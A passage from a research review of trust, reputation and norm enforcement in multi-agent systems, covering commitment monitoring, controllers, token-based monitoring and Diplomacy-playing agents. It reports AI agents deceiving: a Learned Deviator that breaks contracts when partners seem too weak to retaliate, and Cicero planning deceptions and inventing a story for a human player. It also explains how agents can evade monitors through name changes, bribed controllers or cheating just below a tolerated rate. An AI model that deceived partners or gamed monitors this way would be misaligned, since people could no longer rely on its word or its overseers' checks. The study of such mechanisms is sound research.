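- i believes that j is capable of doing α
- i believes that j has the power to achieve φ by doing α
- i believes that j intends to do α

Suppose Agent 1 wants to know when *Shrek* is playing, and the action is for Agent 4 to pass on Agent 6's answer unchanged. Agent 4 lacks the capability if its phone is dead. It lacks the power if Agent 6's answer is wrong, because passing it on would not tell Agent 1 the right time. It lacks the intention if the Royal is paying it to change the answer. A low rating might reflect any of these problems, but they call for different responses. Agent 1 could wait until the phone is working again, but waiting would not help if the Royal had bribed Agent 4.

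Herzig and colleagues call this occurrent trust, because it concerns what j is about to do. They add dispositional trust, which concerns what j would do whenever certain conditions held. For example, Agent 1 might have no interest in films today but believe that Agent 4 would pass on show times correctly if asked. Herzig and colleagues prove that dispositional trust becomes occurrent trust once i has the goal and believes that the conditions for j's capability, power and intention are met.

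Reputation has the same structure, except that a group takes the place of i. Agent 4 has a reputation for passing on answers if doing so could serve a group goal and the group believes that, under the right conditions, Agent 4 has the capability, power and intention to do it. A group belief is one that the members publicly accept. Each member must believe that the group accepts it, but need not believe it personally. This fits Jøsang's point that trust and reputation can differ. By this definition, the values in the 2005 model are closer to trust than to reputation, because each belongs to a single agent.

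The definition brings back the mental states that Muller and Vercouter had removed from lie detection. It requires Agent 1 only to have a belief about Agent 4's intention, not to verify that intention, but Agent 1 still needs some basis for the belief. Ramchurn and colleagues had already observed that models of this type assume knowledge of other agents' motivations.

Hübner, Lorini, Vercouter and Herzig tried to fill this gap with a working program, which they presented at the 2009 workshop. They tested it in the ART testbed, a simulation in which agents appraise paintings and pay one another for opinions on periods they know little about. Their agent believed that another agent would act if it had answered more than 90% of past requests, and that it had the power to help if its past appraisals had been accurate enough and it seemed sincere. The program marked an agent as insincere if its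 appraisal was off by more than ten times the painting's true value, which is a rather crude behavioural test for a state of mind.

Trust required both beliefs and was only as strong as the weaker one, so good appraisals could not make up for a failure to answer. Hübner and colleagues compared four versions of the agent in a population that included honest agents, a cheat and two "lazy" agents, which claimed expertise but never delivered an opinion. The version that used both beliefs earned the most. The version that considered only power kept asking the lazy agents as often as the honest ones. The program did not yet include reputation, so the experiment supports their analysis of trust but does not test their account of reputation.

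## 2005 to 2010: broken promises, other norms and enforcement by peers

The consistency norm would not have caught the "lazy" agents in Hübner and colleagues' test, because an agent that fails to deliver an opinion does not contradict anything. From about 2005, researchers extended detection to broken promises and to norms about other conduct, such as forwarding queries. They also had to decide who would watch the agents and what would happen to those caught.

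### Recording what remains owed

To detect a broken promise, an observer has to know what each agent has promised but not yet done. CASA (Cooperative Agent System Architecture), a multi-agent system written in Java, can build a record of these commitments from the messages that agents send. Heard and Kremer describe how in *Practical Issues in Detecting Broken Social Commitments*, a chapter in the collection edited by Dignum and colleagues. Agents that want to communicate as a group join a "cooperation domain", a program that forwards messages among its members. An observer agent receives every message that passes through the domain.

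The observer checks each message against a list of conversation policies, which Flores and Kremer had defined earlier. Each policy specifies which commitments a message adds to the record and which it deletes:

| Message | Commitment added | Commitment deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The addressee must reply | – |
| Counter-offer | The addressee must reply | The commitment to reply to the earlier offer |
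| Rejection | – | The commitment to reply |
| Acceptance | The debtor must do what the proposal described | The commitment to reply |
| Release, sent by the creditor | – | The commitment it names |

Suppose Agent 1 in the cinema network proposes at 2 pm that Agent 5 tell it by 6 pm if the Royal's show time changes. The observer records that Agent 5 owes Agent 1 a reply. When Agent 5 accepts, the observer replaces that commitment with a new one, to report any change by 6 pm. If Agent 1's user decides at 3 pm to stay at home, Agent 1 can send a release, and the observer deletes the new commitment too. The record always shows what Agent 5 still owes. Agent 5's programmer doesn't need to know about social commitments, as long as the agent behaves in line with the policies.

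Designers can add policies for a particular activity. Heard and Kremer added some for a fish auction, based on earlier work by Venkatraman and Singh. An agent that advertises fish at some price must send the fish if exactly one bid arrives in time, and the bidder must pay if the fish arrives. A message that the fish is bad deletes both commitments. This seems to let a dishonest bidder keep good fish without paying, because the observer can read the complaint but cannot inspect the fish.

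### Proving that an agent did nothing

Usually the only sign of a broken promise is a missing message, so the observer has to see every message that could have fulfilled the promise or ended it. According to Heard and Kremer, the observer must see the commitment being formed, store it and understand its condition, then see no release from it, and finally see something that rules out fulfilment. Several of these requirements proved difficult to meet.

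A promise with no deadline is impossible to break. If Agent 5 promises to send Agent 1 a message but names no time, it can always send the message later. CASA therefore attaches a timeout to each commitment, and the observer treats the commitment as broken if the timeout passes before the debtor fulfils it. An action that makes fulfilment impossible also breaks a commitment, as when a seller that owes one buyer a unique painting delivers it to another. In CASA, unlike in Singh's account of compliance, a debtor that cancels by announcing it won't deliver has not yet broken the commitment and can still deliver before the deadline.

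The observer also has to interpret what an agent promised. CASA lets agents describe conditions in any language, and no finite program can interpret all of them. Heard and Kremer's observer evaluates only conditions that its policies describe explicitly. It can record other promises and delete them when the creditor sends a release, but it cannot detect when an agent breaks them. It would therefore miss a violation of Agent 5's promise unless somebody wrote a policy for it. Even then, the observer would need a way to learn that the Royal had changed its show time.

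The most serious difficulty is that agents can also message each other directly, outside the cooperation domain. If Agent 1 releases Agent 5 from its promise in a private message, the observer will still report a broken promise at 6 pm. Heard and Kremer require agents that form a commitment inside the domain to dissolve it there too, but acknowledge that CASA cannot enforce this.

Missing some messages is therefore a more serious problem for detecting broken promises than for detecting contradictions. An observer that misses one of two contradictory statements usually just fails to catch a liar, while one that misses a promised notice accuses an honest agent. A bystander that knew of Agent 5's promise but overheard only 30% of messages would wrongly suspect Agent 5 70% of the time, even if Agent 5 always sent its notice on time.

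Muller and Vercouter's challenge would help here, because Agent 5 could produce a signed receipt for the notice, but CASA's observer had no such step. Heard and Kremer suggested letting creditors complain and having the observer confirm that the commitment had existed. A creditor is well placed to know whether it received what it was owed, though it can lie. Heard and Kremer also pointed out that an agent whose programmer did not know about the complaint procedure could not take part and would be judged unfairly.

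In initial tests, the observer detected agents that failed to reply to requests, to acknowledge messages when asked to, or to complete the fish auction correctly. Its policies described all of these failures. Heard and Kremer do not report rates of missed or false detections. One of their motivating examples is an agent that calls an item worthless, knowing that it is not, so that others will bid less. The observer would miss this lie because none of the policies they describe makes an agent responsible for the truth of such a statement.

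Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, later extended the languages for describing promises to cover conditions that earlier ones could not express. The event calculus is a logic for working out what holds after a series of events. Chesani and colleagues also remarked that after more than a decade of research, the take-up of social commitments "is yet to come".

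### Sanctions attached to promises

When CASA's observer detected a broken commitment, it only displayed a message or wrote to a log file. For the future, Heard and Kremer considered ejecting agents that broke too many commitments, or providing a service that would tell agents on request how many commitments another agent had broken, much as a Better Business Bureau does for local firms.

Pasquier, Flores and Chaib-draa (2005) objected that systems based on commitments relied on agents to respect whatever commitments they took on. Their model, in *Modelling Flexible Social Commitments and Their Enforcement*, attaches sanctions to each commitment, and enforcing those sanctions gives agents a reason to comply.

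The sanction needed to deter a breach depends on how often breaches are detected. Suppose Agent 5 saves 2 units of effort by not watching the Royal's programme, and observers detect 30% of broken promises. A sanction of 5 units then takes away only 1.5 units on average, so Agent 5 still gains by breaking the promise. To deter it, the sanction would have to exceed 2 / 0.3, or about 6.7 units. This reasoning underlies classical theories of deterrence, such as those of Beccaria and Bentham, whom Pasquier and colleagues cite.

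A sanction known in advance can also let an agent with a better offer elsewhere break its promise and accept the penalty. This can leave everyone better off if the penalty covers the creditor's loss. Sandholm and Lesser had designed contracts on this principle in 1996. The approach is less suitable for false statements, because a creditor that does not know it has been misled cannot claim compensation.

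### A controller for every agent

Grizard and colleagues built a system that detects violations and also responds to them. They adapted two types of norm from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela. A rule comes from an authority, applies to the whole system and carries stated sanctions. They write it as

rule(C, T, S+, S−)

which means that in context C an agent ought to do T, earns the reward S+ if it does, and suffers the sanction S− if it does not. A convention, written convention(C, T), belongs to a smaller group and has no fixed sanction. Each agent that holds the convention decides how to react when another agent breaks it.

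Their example is a file-sharing network in which an agent looking for a file sends a query to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. Every query carries a counter called the time to live (TTL). An agent that receives the query reduces the counter by one and passes the query on only if the result is at least 1. Passing on queries takes processing time, so a selfish agent has a reason to drop them. The rule against this can be paraphrased as follows:

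- C: a trusted neighbour has sent the agent a query with a TTL above 1
- T: the agent passes the query on to its own neighbours with the TTL reduced by one
- S+: the neighbour's record of the agent's reputation rises
- S−: the neighbour's record of the agent's reputation falls

The word "trusted" matters because agents punish offenders by ignoring their queries. Without that word, an agent that ignored an offender would itself break the rule.

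Each agent is paired with a controller, a separate program that monitors all the messages the agent sends and receives. The controller can therefore detect when the agent receives a query but does not forward it, which an occasional bystander could not. It then sends a request to the controller of the neighbour that sent the query to lower the agent's reputation. Each controller keeps reputation values for its agent's neighbours, which the agent can consult when deciding whom to deal with.

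Grizard and colleagues tested the system with 50 agents, each connected to between two and five neighbours. Each agent held 5 to 10 of the 100 files. In each of 15 cycles, the agents sent three to five queries with a TTL of 2. Reputation values ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.8. A controller added 0.01 for each query passed on and subtracted 0.02 for each one dropped. Agents removed any neighbour whose reputation fell below 0.5.

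All the agents obeyed the rule for the first five cycles. One agent then began to drop half of the queries it received from its neighbours. The neighbours started to remove it around cycle 9. It received no files from cycle 11 onward, and by cycle 12 no other agent was passing on its queries.

This is faster than the published settings suggest. If a controller changes the offender's reputation only for queries from its own agent, of which there are at most five per cycle, the expected loss is 0.025 per cycle. Falling from 0.8 to 0.5 would then take 12 cycles, not about four. The controllers may have shared their observations more widely than the rule implies, or counted a dropped query more than once. The test shows the mechanism working from detection to exclusion, but with only one offender, which did not try to evade the controllers.

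### How much cheating the numbers allow

The rewards and sanctions also determine how often an agent can break the rule without being excluded. Grizard and colleagues do not calculate this, but it follows from their settings. If an agent violates the rule in a share v of cases, its reputation changes on average by

(1 − v) × S+ − v × |S−|

per query. This is zero when v = S+ / (S+ + |S−|), which can be called the tolerated violation rate. With S+ = 0.01 and S− = −0.02, it is 0.01 / 0.03, or one third. Below this rate, an agent's reputation does not fall on average. The same formula gives the following results for other rates:

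| Share of queries dropped | Average change per query | Queries needed to fall from 0.8 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.010 | Does not fall on average |
| 20% | +0.004 | Does not fall on average |
| 33.3% | 0 | Does not fall on average |
| 40% | −0.002 | 150 |
| 50% | −0.005 | 60 |
| 100% | −0.020 | 15 |

The agent in the experiment dropped 50% of queries, well above the limit. If it had dropped 30%, its neighbours would probably have kept it for the whole simulation. An agent that knows the settings can do better by dropping every third query, because two rewards of 0.01 offset each sanction of 0.02.

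A designer can lower the tolerated rate by making the sanction harsher, for example to 10% with S− = −0.09. But the controller cannot distinguish a selfish agent from a phone with a poor connection, so the harsher sanction would also exclude an honest agent that fails to pass on 15% of queries. With no reward for compliance, the tolerated rate would be zero. At the original sanction of 0.02, every agent would be excluded after its sixteenth failure, however many queries it had passed on.

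The calculation treats all violations as equally serious. This is reasonable for file queries, most of which matter little, but less so for lies. If Agent 4 earned 0.01 for each true show time and lost 0.02 for each false one, it could offset every false answer about *Shrek* with two true answers about films nobody wanted to see. A designer could prevent this by making the sanction depend on the harm done, if the controller could measure it.

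### Permanent exclusion and trusted controllers

Exclusion in this system is permanent. Once an agent's neighbours have removed it, they ignore its queries and send it none, so it cannot earn rewards and recover. Grizard and colleagues mention that a more forgiving system could let an excluded agent keep earning rewards, perhaps by having its neighbours still send it queries to pass on but refuse to answer its own.

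Permanent exclusion makes bad luck more damaging. If an agent drops one query in three at random, its reputation has no downward trend, but ordinary fluctuations would eventually take it below 0.5, after roughly a thousand queries on average. The dip would matter little if the agent could recover.

Exclusion is also permanent only for the excluded identity. A newcomer's reputation starts at 0.8, so an excluded agent that can rejoin under a new name can commit 15 more violations before its reputation reaches the threshold. A lower starting value would reduce this allowance but would also disadvantage honest newcomers.

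The system also depends on its controllers. Grizard and colleagues assume that the controllers are trustworthy and deployed by a trusted third party, and suggest that internet providers could host them. The reputation values are decentralised, but the agents' owners have to agree on whom to trust with the monitoring. If the Royal bribed Agent 4's controller, the controller could leave Agent 4's violations unreported. A malicious controller could also falsely accuse the agent it monitors, because controllers send each other only requests to change a reputation, with no messages that others could check. The design has no equivalent of the challenge that Agent 4 could use to clear its name.

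Controllers must also be able to read agents' messages. Grizard and colleagues argue that this is not intrusive because communication is public, but users who encrypt their messages evidently want them kept private. Running one controller per agent also costs money, and *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) considered who should pay for monitoring.

Conventions depend less on a central authority. Agents that search for rare files may want a high TTL, while others want a low TTL to keep the network fast. A controller reports breaches of a convention to its own agent, which can keep a separate reputation value for these breaches and look for neighbours with similar preferences. An agent excluded for breaking a convention may therefore have done nothing dishonest. Grizard and colleagues had not finished implementing this part when they published the paper.

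### L.I.A.R.: control by the agents themselves

Muller, a co-author of the controller system along with Vercouter, also worked with him on a design in which the agents control one another. Their model L.I.A.R., which Muller and Vercouter had described by 2008 and published in *Applied Artificial Intelligence* in 2010, combines several elements that their earlier papers had treated in a narrower form:

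- Social commitments represent the interactions that an agent observes.
- Social norms and social policies allow agents to define which interactions are acceptable and to evaluate the ones they observe.
- A reputation model lets any agent sanction another.

Their 2006 paper was about lies, while L.I.A.R. deals more generally with whether interactions are acceptable. In the cinema network, an agent could in principle apply the same approach to Agent 4's false show time and Agent 5's failure to report a change, because messages and promises both create commitments.

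Muller and Vercouter argue that this kind of control suits open, decentralised systems better than cryptographic security or a central institution does. It does not interfere with the agents' inner workings, and no central institution has to run it. Agent 1 would not need a trusted controller to tell it about Agent 4, but it would have to do more of the checking itself, and its records would have gaps that a full-time controller's would not.

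They tested L.I.A.R. in a peer-to-peer framework and report that it computed reputation levels quickly, precisely and efficiently. The levels adapted to changes, and agents could use them to identify and isolate harmful agents and find good partners. This is the most direct experimental support for their claim that agents can enforce norms without a central authority, though reputation can reflect only violations that some agent detects.

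### Sorting violations before responding

In Grizard and colleagues' experiment, the controller subtracts 0.02 for each dropped query, whether, for example, the agent was selfish, had a flat battery or recognised that the query would spread a virus. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a system should distinguish such cases before it responds. They separate unintentional violations from four types of intentional violation, which they call disobedience.

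One of their examples is a driverless taxi that exceeds the speed limit. It may do so just to arrive sooner, in which case it would prefer nobody to notice. If the passenger is having a medical emergency, it has a justification and can expect to avoid a fine. Another driverless car always speeds because its owner wants everyone to see that he can afford the fines, so the usual penalty serves his purpose. The table applies their distinctions to an agent that drops queries:

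| Type | Why the agent drops queries | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional violation | Its battery failed | A milder response, and better information or design |
| Direct disobedience | It wants to save processing time and hopes nobody notices | A sanction, and a review of the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The queries would spread a virus | The system records the violation but waives or reduces the sanction |
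| Civil disobedience | It protests openly that phones have to do as much work as desktop computers | A sanction, and a record for those who review the rule |
| Trolling | It wants attention and boasts about dropping them | A sanction, with no influence on reform of the rule |

The proposed procedure monitors, classifies and responds. It opens a record for every observed event and works out which norms applied and whether the agent violated any of them. If information is missing, it tries to obtain it before classifying the case. It then tests the possible types in a fixed order:

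1. If the agent offers a valid justification and the enforcement policy allows a waiver, the case is an exception.
2. If the agent offers a valid excuse, the violation is unintentional.
3. If the agent declares the violation publicly, gives a valid explanation, presents it as a protest and accepts the sanction, it is civil disobedience.
4. If the agent declares it publicly, gives no reason, and shows signs of provocation and of wanting the sanction, it is trolling.
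5. Any other violation is direct disobedience.

Each violation gets exactly one type, and if new evidence changes the type, the record shows the change. This prevents an institution from quietly reclassifying a favoured agent's lie as a mistake.

Slavkovik and colleagues classify agents by what they do and say, so the procedure needs no access to an agent's program. But the categories are partly about intention, for which the evidence is weak. An agent with an undiscovered bug cannot offer the bug as an excuse, so the fifth step would classify its violation as deliberate. The consistency norm avoids this mistake because, under that norm, a confirmed lie implies nothing about intent.

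A dishonest agent could also invent an excuse. The procedure accepts a reason if it is relevant, fits the agent's account of what happened and does not conflict with highly reliable evidence. Few controllers could disprove a claim that an agent's battery was flat. But an excuse is a public statement, so agents could record it as a commitment and compare it with other commitments. For example, Agent 4 would contradict itself if it blamed a flat battery when Agent 2 challenged it but told Agent 3 that it had been online all afternoon.

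When the sanction is a loss of reputation, waiving it can also hide an agent's unreliability. An agent with a faulty battery may not deserve punishment, but Agent 1 may still need to avoid it when choosing a reliable relay. The proposed procedure could allow for this because it records a violation even if it waives the sanction. Agent 1 could then use the full record to predict whether the other agent will relay its next query, and disregard excused violations when deciding whether to exclude that agent.

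Slavkovik and colleagues did not test the procedure. They argue that a toy system with a narrow domain would have taught them no more about the procedure's weaknesses than conceptual analysis. This leaves open how often it would misclassify real violations. Such errors matter because the procedure assumes an infallible institution and gives agents no way to appeal. They leave appeals to future work.

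## 2016 to 2023: incentives to monitor and to keep agreements

In the 2000s, researchers designing peer-to-peer systems assumed that someone would watch the agents and that an agent caught breaking a norm would care about losing its reputation. Both assumptions depend on incentives, because watching takes effort and a bad reputation doesn't harm an agent that can discard it. Later researchers used game theory, the mathematical study of how agents choose when their interests conflict, to work out when self-interested agents would monitor each other and keep their agreements.

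### Charging for use instead of fining violators

The most direct way to pay monitors would be with fines collected from violators, but a violator can avoid a fine by leaving and returning under another identity. Alechina, Halpern, Kash and Logan make this objection in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* and add that Grizard and colleagues' exclusion system has the same weakness. Using multiple identities to defeat a system's controls is called a Sybil attack.

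Their solution is to charge agents for using the system, whether or not they violate anything. Agents pay in tokens, a virtual currency with no value outside the system, and earn tokens by catching violations.

The original example is a website where agents post content. In the cinema network, the equivalent could be a public board for show times, with a norm against posting false ones. Before a post appears, another agent, the monitor, can check it against the cinema's own programme. The model assumes that a check always exposes a false post and that the monitor can prove what it found.

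In each round, one random agent has something to post. Posting is worth 1 to that agent, and checking a post costs the monitor a smaller amount, α. Suppose for now that all false posts are honest mistakes and that they make up a share b of the total. The procedure is then:

1. The poster pays one token to a random agent.
2. Every agent with fewer than k tokens volunteers to check the post, and the system picks one volunteer at random.
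3. If the post is accurate, it appears on the board and the monitor earns nothing.
4. If the post is false, the monitor discards it and receives 1/b tokens from a random agent that has at least that many.

If one post in five is false, the reward is five tokens. A monitor earns it on average once in every five checks, or one token per check, which is the price of a post. An agent cannot earn tokens by pretending to check, because the reward requires proof of a violation.

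The tokens pass between agents so that their total number stays constant. If a central organisation collected the fees and paid the rewards, a lucky run for the monitors would create so many tokens that nobody would need to volunteer, and an unlucky run would leave too few for agents to post. But passing tokens between agents means that an agent that did nothing wrong can suddenly lose five tokens to somebody else's monitor. The designers also simulated taking one token from each of five agents, which worked too but left more agents with no tokens.

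Their main theorem concerns a rule under which each agent volunteers whenever it has fewer than k tokens. If the agents are patient and numerous enough, there is a k for which no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating while the others follow the rule. This is called an approximate Nash equilibrium. An agent volunteers because it may otherwise run out of tokens before it next wants to post, and it stops at k because more tokens are not worth the effort of earning them. There is always a volunteer in this equilibrium, so monitors check every post and no false show time appears.

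In another, much worse equilibrium, nobody volunteers and every post appears unchecked. No single agent would gain by starting to check, so the designer has to announce the better threshold and get enough agents to follow it.

Monitoring is also worthwhile only if false posts do enough harm. If each false post does harm C to the system, a round without checks is worth 1 − bC on average, and a round with checks is worth 1 − b − α. With b = 0.2 and α = 0.1, checking is worthwhile if C is above 1.5, where 1 is the value of a post.

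### Deliberate violations

Perfect monitoring is possible only when violations are unintentional. Suppose the Royal pays agents to post false show times, so that a false post is worth κ to the poster, where κ is greater than 1. If monitors caught every false post, no agent would submit one. Monitors would then find nothing, earn nothing and stop checking, which would make false posts profitable again. Alechina and colleagues use this argument to prove that no equilibrium with perfect enforcement exists.

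They can still make violations as rare as the designer likes. After each post arrives, the system has it checked with probability 1 − 1/κ, where κ is the value of an unchecked false post and an honest post is worth 1. If κ is 2, the system checks half of all posts. A false post then has an even chance of earning 2 or nothing, so it is worth 1 on average, the same as an honest one.

This leaves agents indifferent between honesty and lying, so the system needs another way to control how often they lie. The designer picks a tolerable share of false posts, β\*, and pays monitors 1/β\* tokens for each one they find. If the observed share β drifts away from the target, the system changes the probability of a check to

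1 − β\* / (βκ)

With κ = 2 and a target of 5%, an observed share of 10% raises the probability of a check from 50% to 75%. A false post is then worth only 0.5 on average, so agents have a reason to submit fewer. If the observed share falls to 4%, the probability drops to 37.5% and lying becomes profitable again. The system must allow this because monitors need some violations to find. At the target, half of the false posts go unchecked, so false posts that appear on the board make up 2.5% of all posts submitted.

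The designer also has to know how much an agent gains by lying. If the Royal raised its payment until a false post was worth 10, a false post would still gain 5 on average when the system checked half of the posts. The system would have to check 90% of posts to remove the advantage.

### Newcomers without tokens

A new agent starts with no tokens, so it cannot post until it has caught a violation or happened to receive another agent's fee. This prevents an agent from spending its tokens, leaving without monitoring, and returning for more. In Grizard and colleagues' system, by contrast, a newcomer started with enough reputation to commit 15 violations.

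The protection burdens honest newcomers. If one post in five is false, a newcomer has to make five checks on average before it earns its first reward. But it at least has a way to gain acceptance, which an agent with an "unknown" reputation may not have if nobody is willing to deal with it.

A violator loses only the discarded post and the token it paid. The system keeps no record of the violation, so the violator has no bad reputation to escape by changing its name. But other agents also cannot use its past conduct to decide whether to believe it elsewhere.

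Two agents might try to exploit the rewards by having one submit a false post for the other to find. But they cannot arrange who checks the post or who pays the reward, and on average they are as likely to pay it as to collect it. A malicious agent that doesn't care about its own gain is harder to stop. In the basic version, all agents keep a shared account of how many tokens each agent has and halt the system if they disagree, so one agent can force a halt by lying about the account. Alechina and colleagues suggest using established methods for reaching agreement among unreliable computers.

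They simulated 1,000 agents with an average of two tokens each, k = 5 and b = 0.2. Even from a very unequal start, the distribution of tokens settled close to the predicted one after about five rounds per agent. The simulated agents followed the threshold rule automatically, so the results support the predictions about the token supply but do not test whether real agents would choose the rule.

The method covers only norms that forbid a single action or state. It could detect a false show time, but not Agent 5's failure to report a change by 6 pm. It also works only when nobody can dispute whether a norm was violated. In *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues later considered systems such as Wikipedia, where agents may legitimately disagree about borderline cases. They combined tokens with peer prediction, a technique that rewards judges based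 on how their verdicts relate to those of other judges.

### Breaking agreements in Diplomacy

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on promises at the AI company DeepMind. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They can negotiate in private before each turn, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing obliges them to do what they agreed.

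The researchers took agents that already played well without communicating and gave them a way to make contracts. A contract lists the moves that each of two players may make on the next turn, and any other move is a violation. All moves are public, so the partner detects every broken promise immediately and with certainty, which CASA's observer could not do.

They tested two negotiation protocols. Under Mutual Proposal, two agents can agree only to keep the peace, which rules out moving into each other's territory or helping anyone else do so. The agreement takes effect if both propose it. Under Propose-Choose, each agent offers every other agent a contract that fixes the moves of all of both agents' units. Each agent then chooses one of the contracts it has offered or received, and two agents have a deal if they choose the same one.

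An agent evaluates a contract by simulating how the next turn might go with and without it. Under Propose-Choose, it looks for contracts with a high product of the two partners' gains, a criterion called the Nash bargaining solution. For example, a contract that raises their chances of winning by 2 and 3 percentage points (a product of 6) beats one that raises them by 4 and 1 (a product of 4). Partners are also more likely to accept balanced contracts.

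The agents differed in how they treated contracts:

| Agent | Its own contracts | Response to a partner that breaks one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps them | None |
| Simple Deviator | Chooses its moves as if it had made no contract | None |
| Conditional Deviator | Assumes its partner will comply, and breaks the contract whenever that looks better | None |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps them | Makes no more contracts with that partner |
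| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps them | Chooses moves that also reduce that partner's chance of winning |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps them until a breach looks profitable and its partners look too weak to retaliate | None |

After a breach, a Sanctioning Agent maximises its own estimated chance of winning minus the offender's, giving both equal weight. It continues to do so until the game ends. The main results were:

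| Match | Result |
|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiators against agents that cannot communicate | Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often |
| Conditional Deviators against Baseline Negotiators | Deviators won two to three times as often |
| Conditional Deviators against Binary Negotiators | Deviators had a much smaller advantage, or none |
| Conditional Deviators against a majority of Sanctioning Agents | Deviators won much less often |
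| One Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents | The deviator won 1.7% more often under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% under Propose-Choose |

Refusing further contracts was a fairly weak sanction, because the deviator kept what it had gained and could still deal with everyone else. Active punishment worked better, but the punisher lost some of its own chances.

The Learned Deviator's 1.7% advantage adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to its chance of winning, if every game has one winner. It kept 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. Kramár and colleagues conclude that sanctions made its communication almost entirely truthful.

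That describes the average contract fairly, but a reputation system would have trouble anticipating this agent's betrayal. Under Mutual Proposal, the agent first broke a contract on turn 82 on average, in games of about 101 turns, and it won 53% of the games in which it broke one. It broke contracts when it was already well placed, so the breaches do not explain all of those wins. A rating equal to the share of promises kept would have been close to perfect just before the first breach. Until then, the agent had kept promises it had little reason to break, which would be discounted under Ramchurn and colleagues' definition of trust.

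The sanctions were also not completely stable. When many agents break contracts, punishing them takes a lot of resources, and an agent may do better by leaving the punishment to others or by breaking contracts itself. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a summary for general readers, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) say cooperation could gradually erode as agents learn this. They suggest that repeated games or a reputation system may be necessary. Either would give agents a reason to keep contracts even at the end of a game, provided they could not enter the next one under a new name.

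Research on Diplomacy soon moved from fixed contracts to ordinary language. Bakhtin, Hu and colleagues (2022) presented Cicero, a system built at Meta and the first to play at human level in the version of the game where players talk freely. Its developers tried to make it honest, but *AI Deception* (2023) reports from the game transcripts that it planned deceptions in advance and broke deals. Cicero also explained an absence to a human player by making up a story about a girlfriend, a lie that a record of promised moves could not have exposed.

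*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) then tested Cicero in about two dozen games with people and found that its success came more from tactics than from communication. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared how people and language models negotiate, and *Should I Trust You?* (2025) tried to detect deceptive proposals. The DeepMind experiments remain useful because their contracts were exact, so the researchers could count every breach.

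### Judging only those who commit

Sanctioning Agents punish only partners that have broken a contract with them. In a large population, an agent may never meet the same partner twice, so agents have to respond to how their partners treated others. In *Words are not Wind*, first circulated in 2023, Krellner and Han (2025) studied whether reputation could make agents keep promises under these conditions.

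Their model uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give up 1 unit of payoff so that the other gains b. Two agents in the cinema network face this problem if each wants the other to pass on its queries but would rather save its own battery.

Before they play, the two can make a joint commitment to cooperate, which comes into force only if both are willing. Each then pays an arrangement cost c_a. Everyone else watches and judges by a simple rule:

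- If the two made a commitment, cooperating earns a good opinion and defecting earns a bad one.
- If they made no commitment, nobody changes their opinion, whatever the players do.

An agent can therefore refuse a commitment without harming its reputation, which solves a problem with earlier judging rules. Suppose Agent 1 thinks Agent 4 is a liar and refuses to pass on its query. If the rule condemns every refusal, Agent 1 loses reputation for protecting itself. A rule that excuses refusals to help bad agents makes the judgement depend on each observer's opinion of Agent 4. Agent 2 may still trust Agent 4 and so think worse of Agent 1 for refusing. Such disagreements can spread until reputations are of little use. Krellner and Han avoid them because observers can agree on whether an agent made a public commitment, even if they disagree about Agent 4.

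The rule also works only if observers don't blame agents for refusing. If they did, an untrustworthy agent could pressure others into dealing with it just by offering to commit.

The model includes nine strategies, which combine three rules for when to commit (always, never, or only with trusted partners) with three for when to cooperate (always, never, or only under a commitment). Three of them illustrate the main dynamics. A careful keeper commits only with partners it trusts and cooperates only under a commitment. A naive keeper commits with anyone and keeps its word. A faker also commits only with partners it trusts, but then defects. (Another kind of faker commits with anyone, but it was less common in the simulations.)

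Observers mistake cooperation for defection, or the reverse, with probability ε. In the long run, a share 1 − ε of observers therefore trust an agent that keeps its commitments, and a share ε trust a faker. With b = 5.5, c_a = 1 and ε = 0.01, the payoff formula gives the following averages for the agent in each row:

| | Against a careful keeper | Against a naive keeper | Against a faker |
|---|---|---|---|
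| Careful keeper | 3.43 | 3.465 | −0.02 |
| Naive keeper | 3.465 | 3.5 | −1.98 |
| Faker | 0.045 | 4.455 | −0.0001 |

Fakers do badly among careful keepers, who almost never commit with them. But when fakers are rare, naive keepers do slightly better than careful ones because they never turn down an honest partner by mistake. As naive keepers spread, fakers can exploit them, and careful keepers regain the advantage.

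Krellner and Han simulated this process with 100 agents that occasionally copied more successful ones or switched strategy at random. All of them began by refusing to commit or cooperate. Careful keepers became the most common strategy at moderate benefits, alongside naive keepers and a few fakers. With 1% errors, agents cooperated more than 70% of the time in almost every case where

b − 1 > c_a

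This condition means that a kept commitment is worth more than its cost. If the condition does not hold, agents do better by avoiding commitments. Cooperation was close to 90% without errors. With 5% errors, it was sometimes high but dropped considerably when the benefit was very large compared with the cost of the arrangement.

Larger benefits reduced cooperation because they increased what an agent lost by mistakenly rejecting an honest partner, so naive keepers spread, and then fakers did too. A higher arrangement cost could counteract this, and Krellner and Han suggest that expensive weddings might have a similar function.

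They tested only this one judging rule, so the results do not show which rules work best. They propose also giving credit for cooperation without a commitment, which would help an agent that nobody trusts. Under the tested rule, such an agent gets no more commitments and cannot redeem itself unless it meets a naive partner. This resembles permanent exclusion in Grizard and colleagues' system.

The simulations also assume that everyone sees every interaction and knows for certain whether the players had committed. Agents that overheard only some of the messages would not meet these conditions. The model does not include false witnesses, although Krellner and Han note that fakers could benefit from smearing honest agents.

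A faker could get around the system more directly by changing its name after each betrayal. Agents in the model trust strangers, so the faker would earn 4.5 every time. A careful keeper among other careful keepers earns 3.43, so changing names would be unprofitable only if each new name reduced the faker's payoff by slightly more than 1. Distrusting strangers would stop the faker, but if every agent did so, no agent could make a first commitment and build a reputation.

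### Who watches and who pays

The three designs place the costs of enforcement on different agents:

| | Tokens for monitoring | Sanctions in Diplomacy | Joint commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
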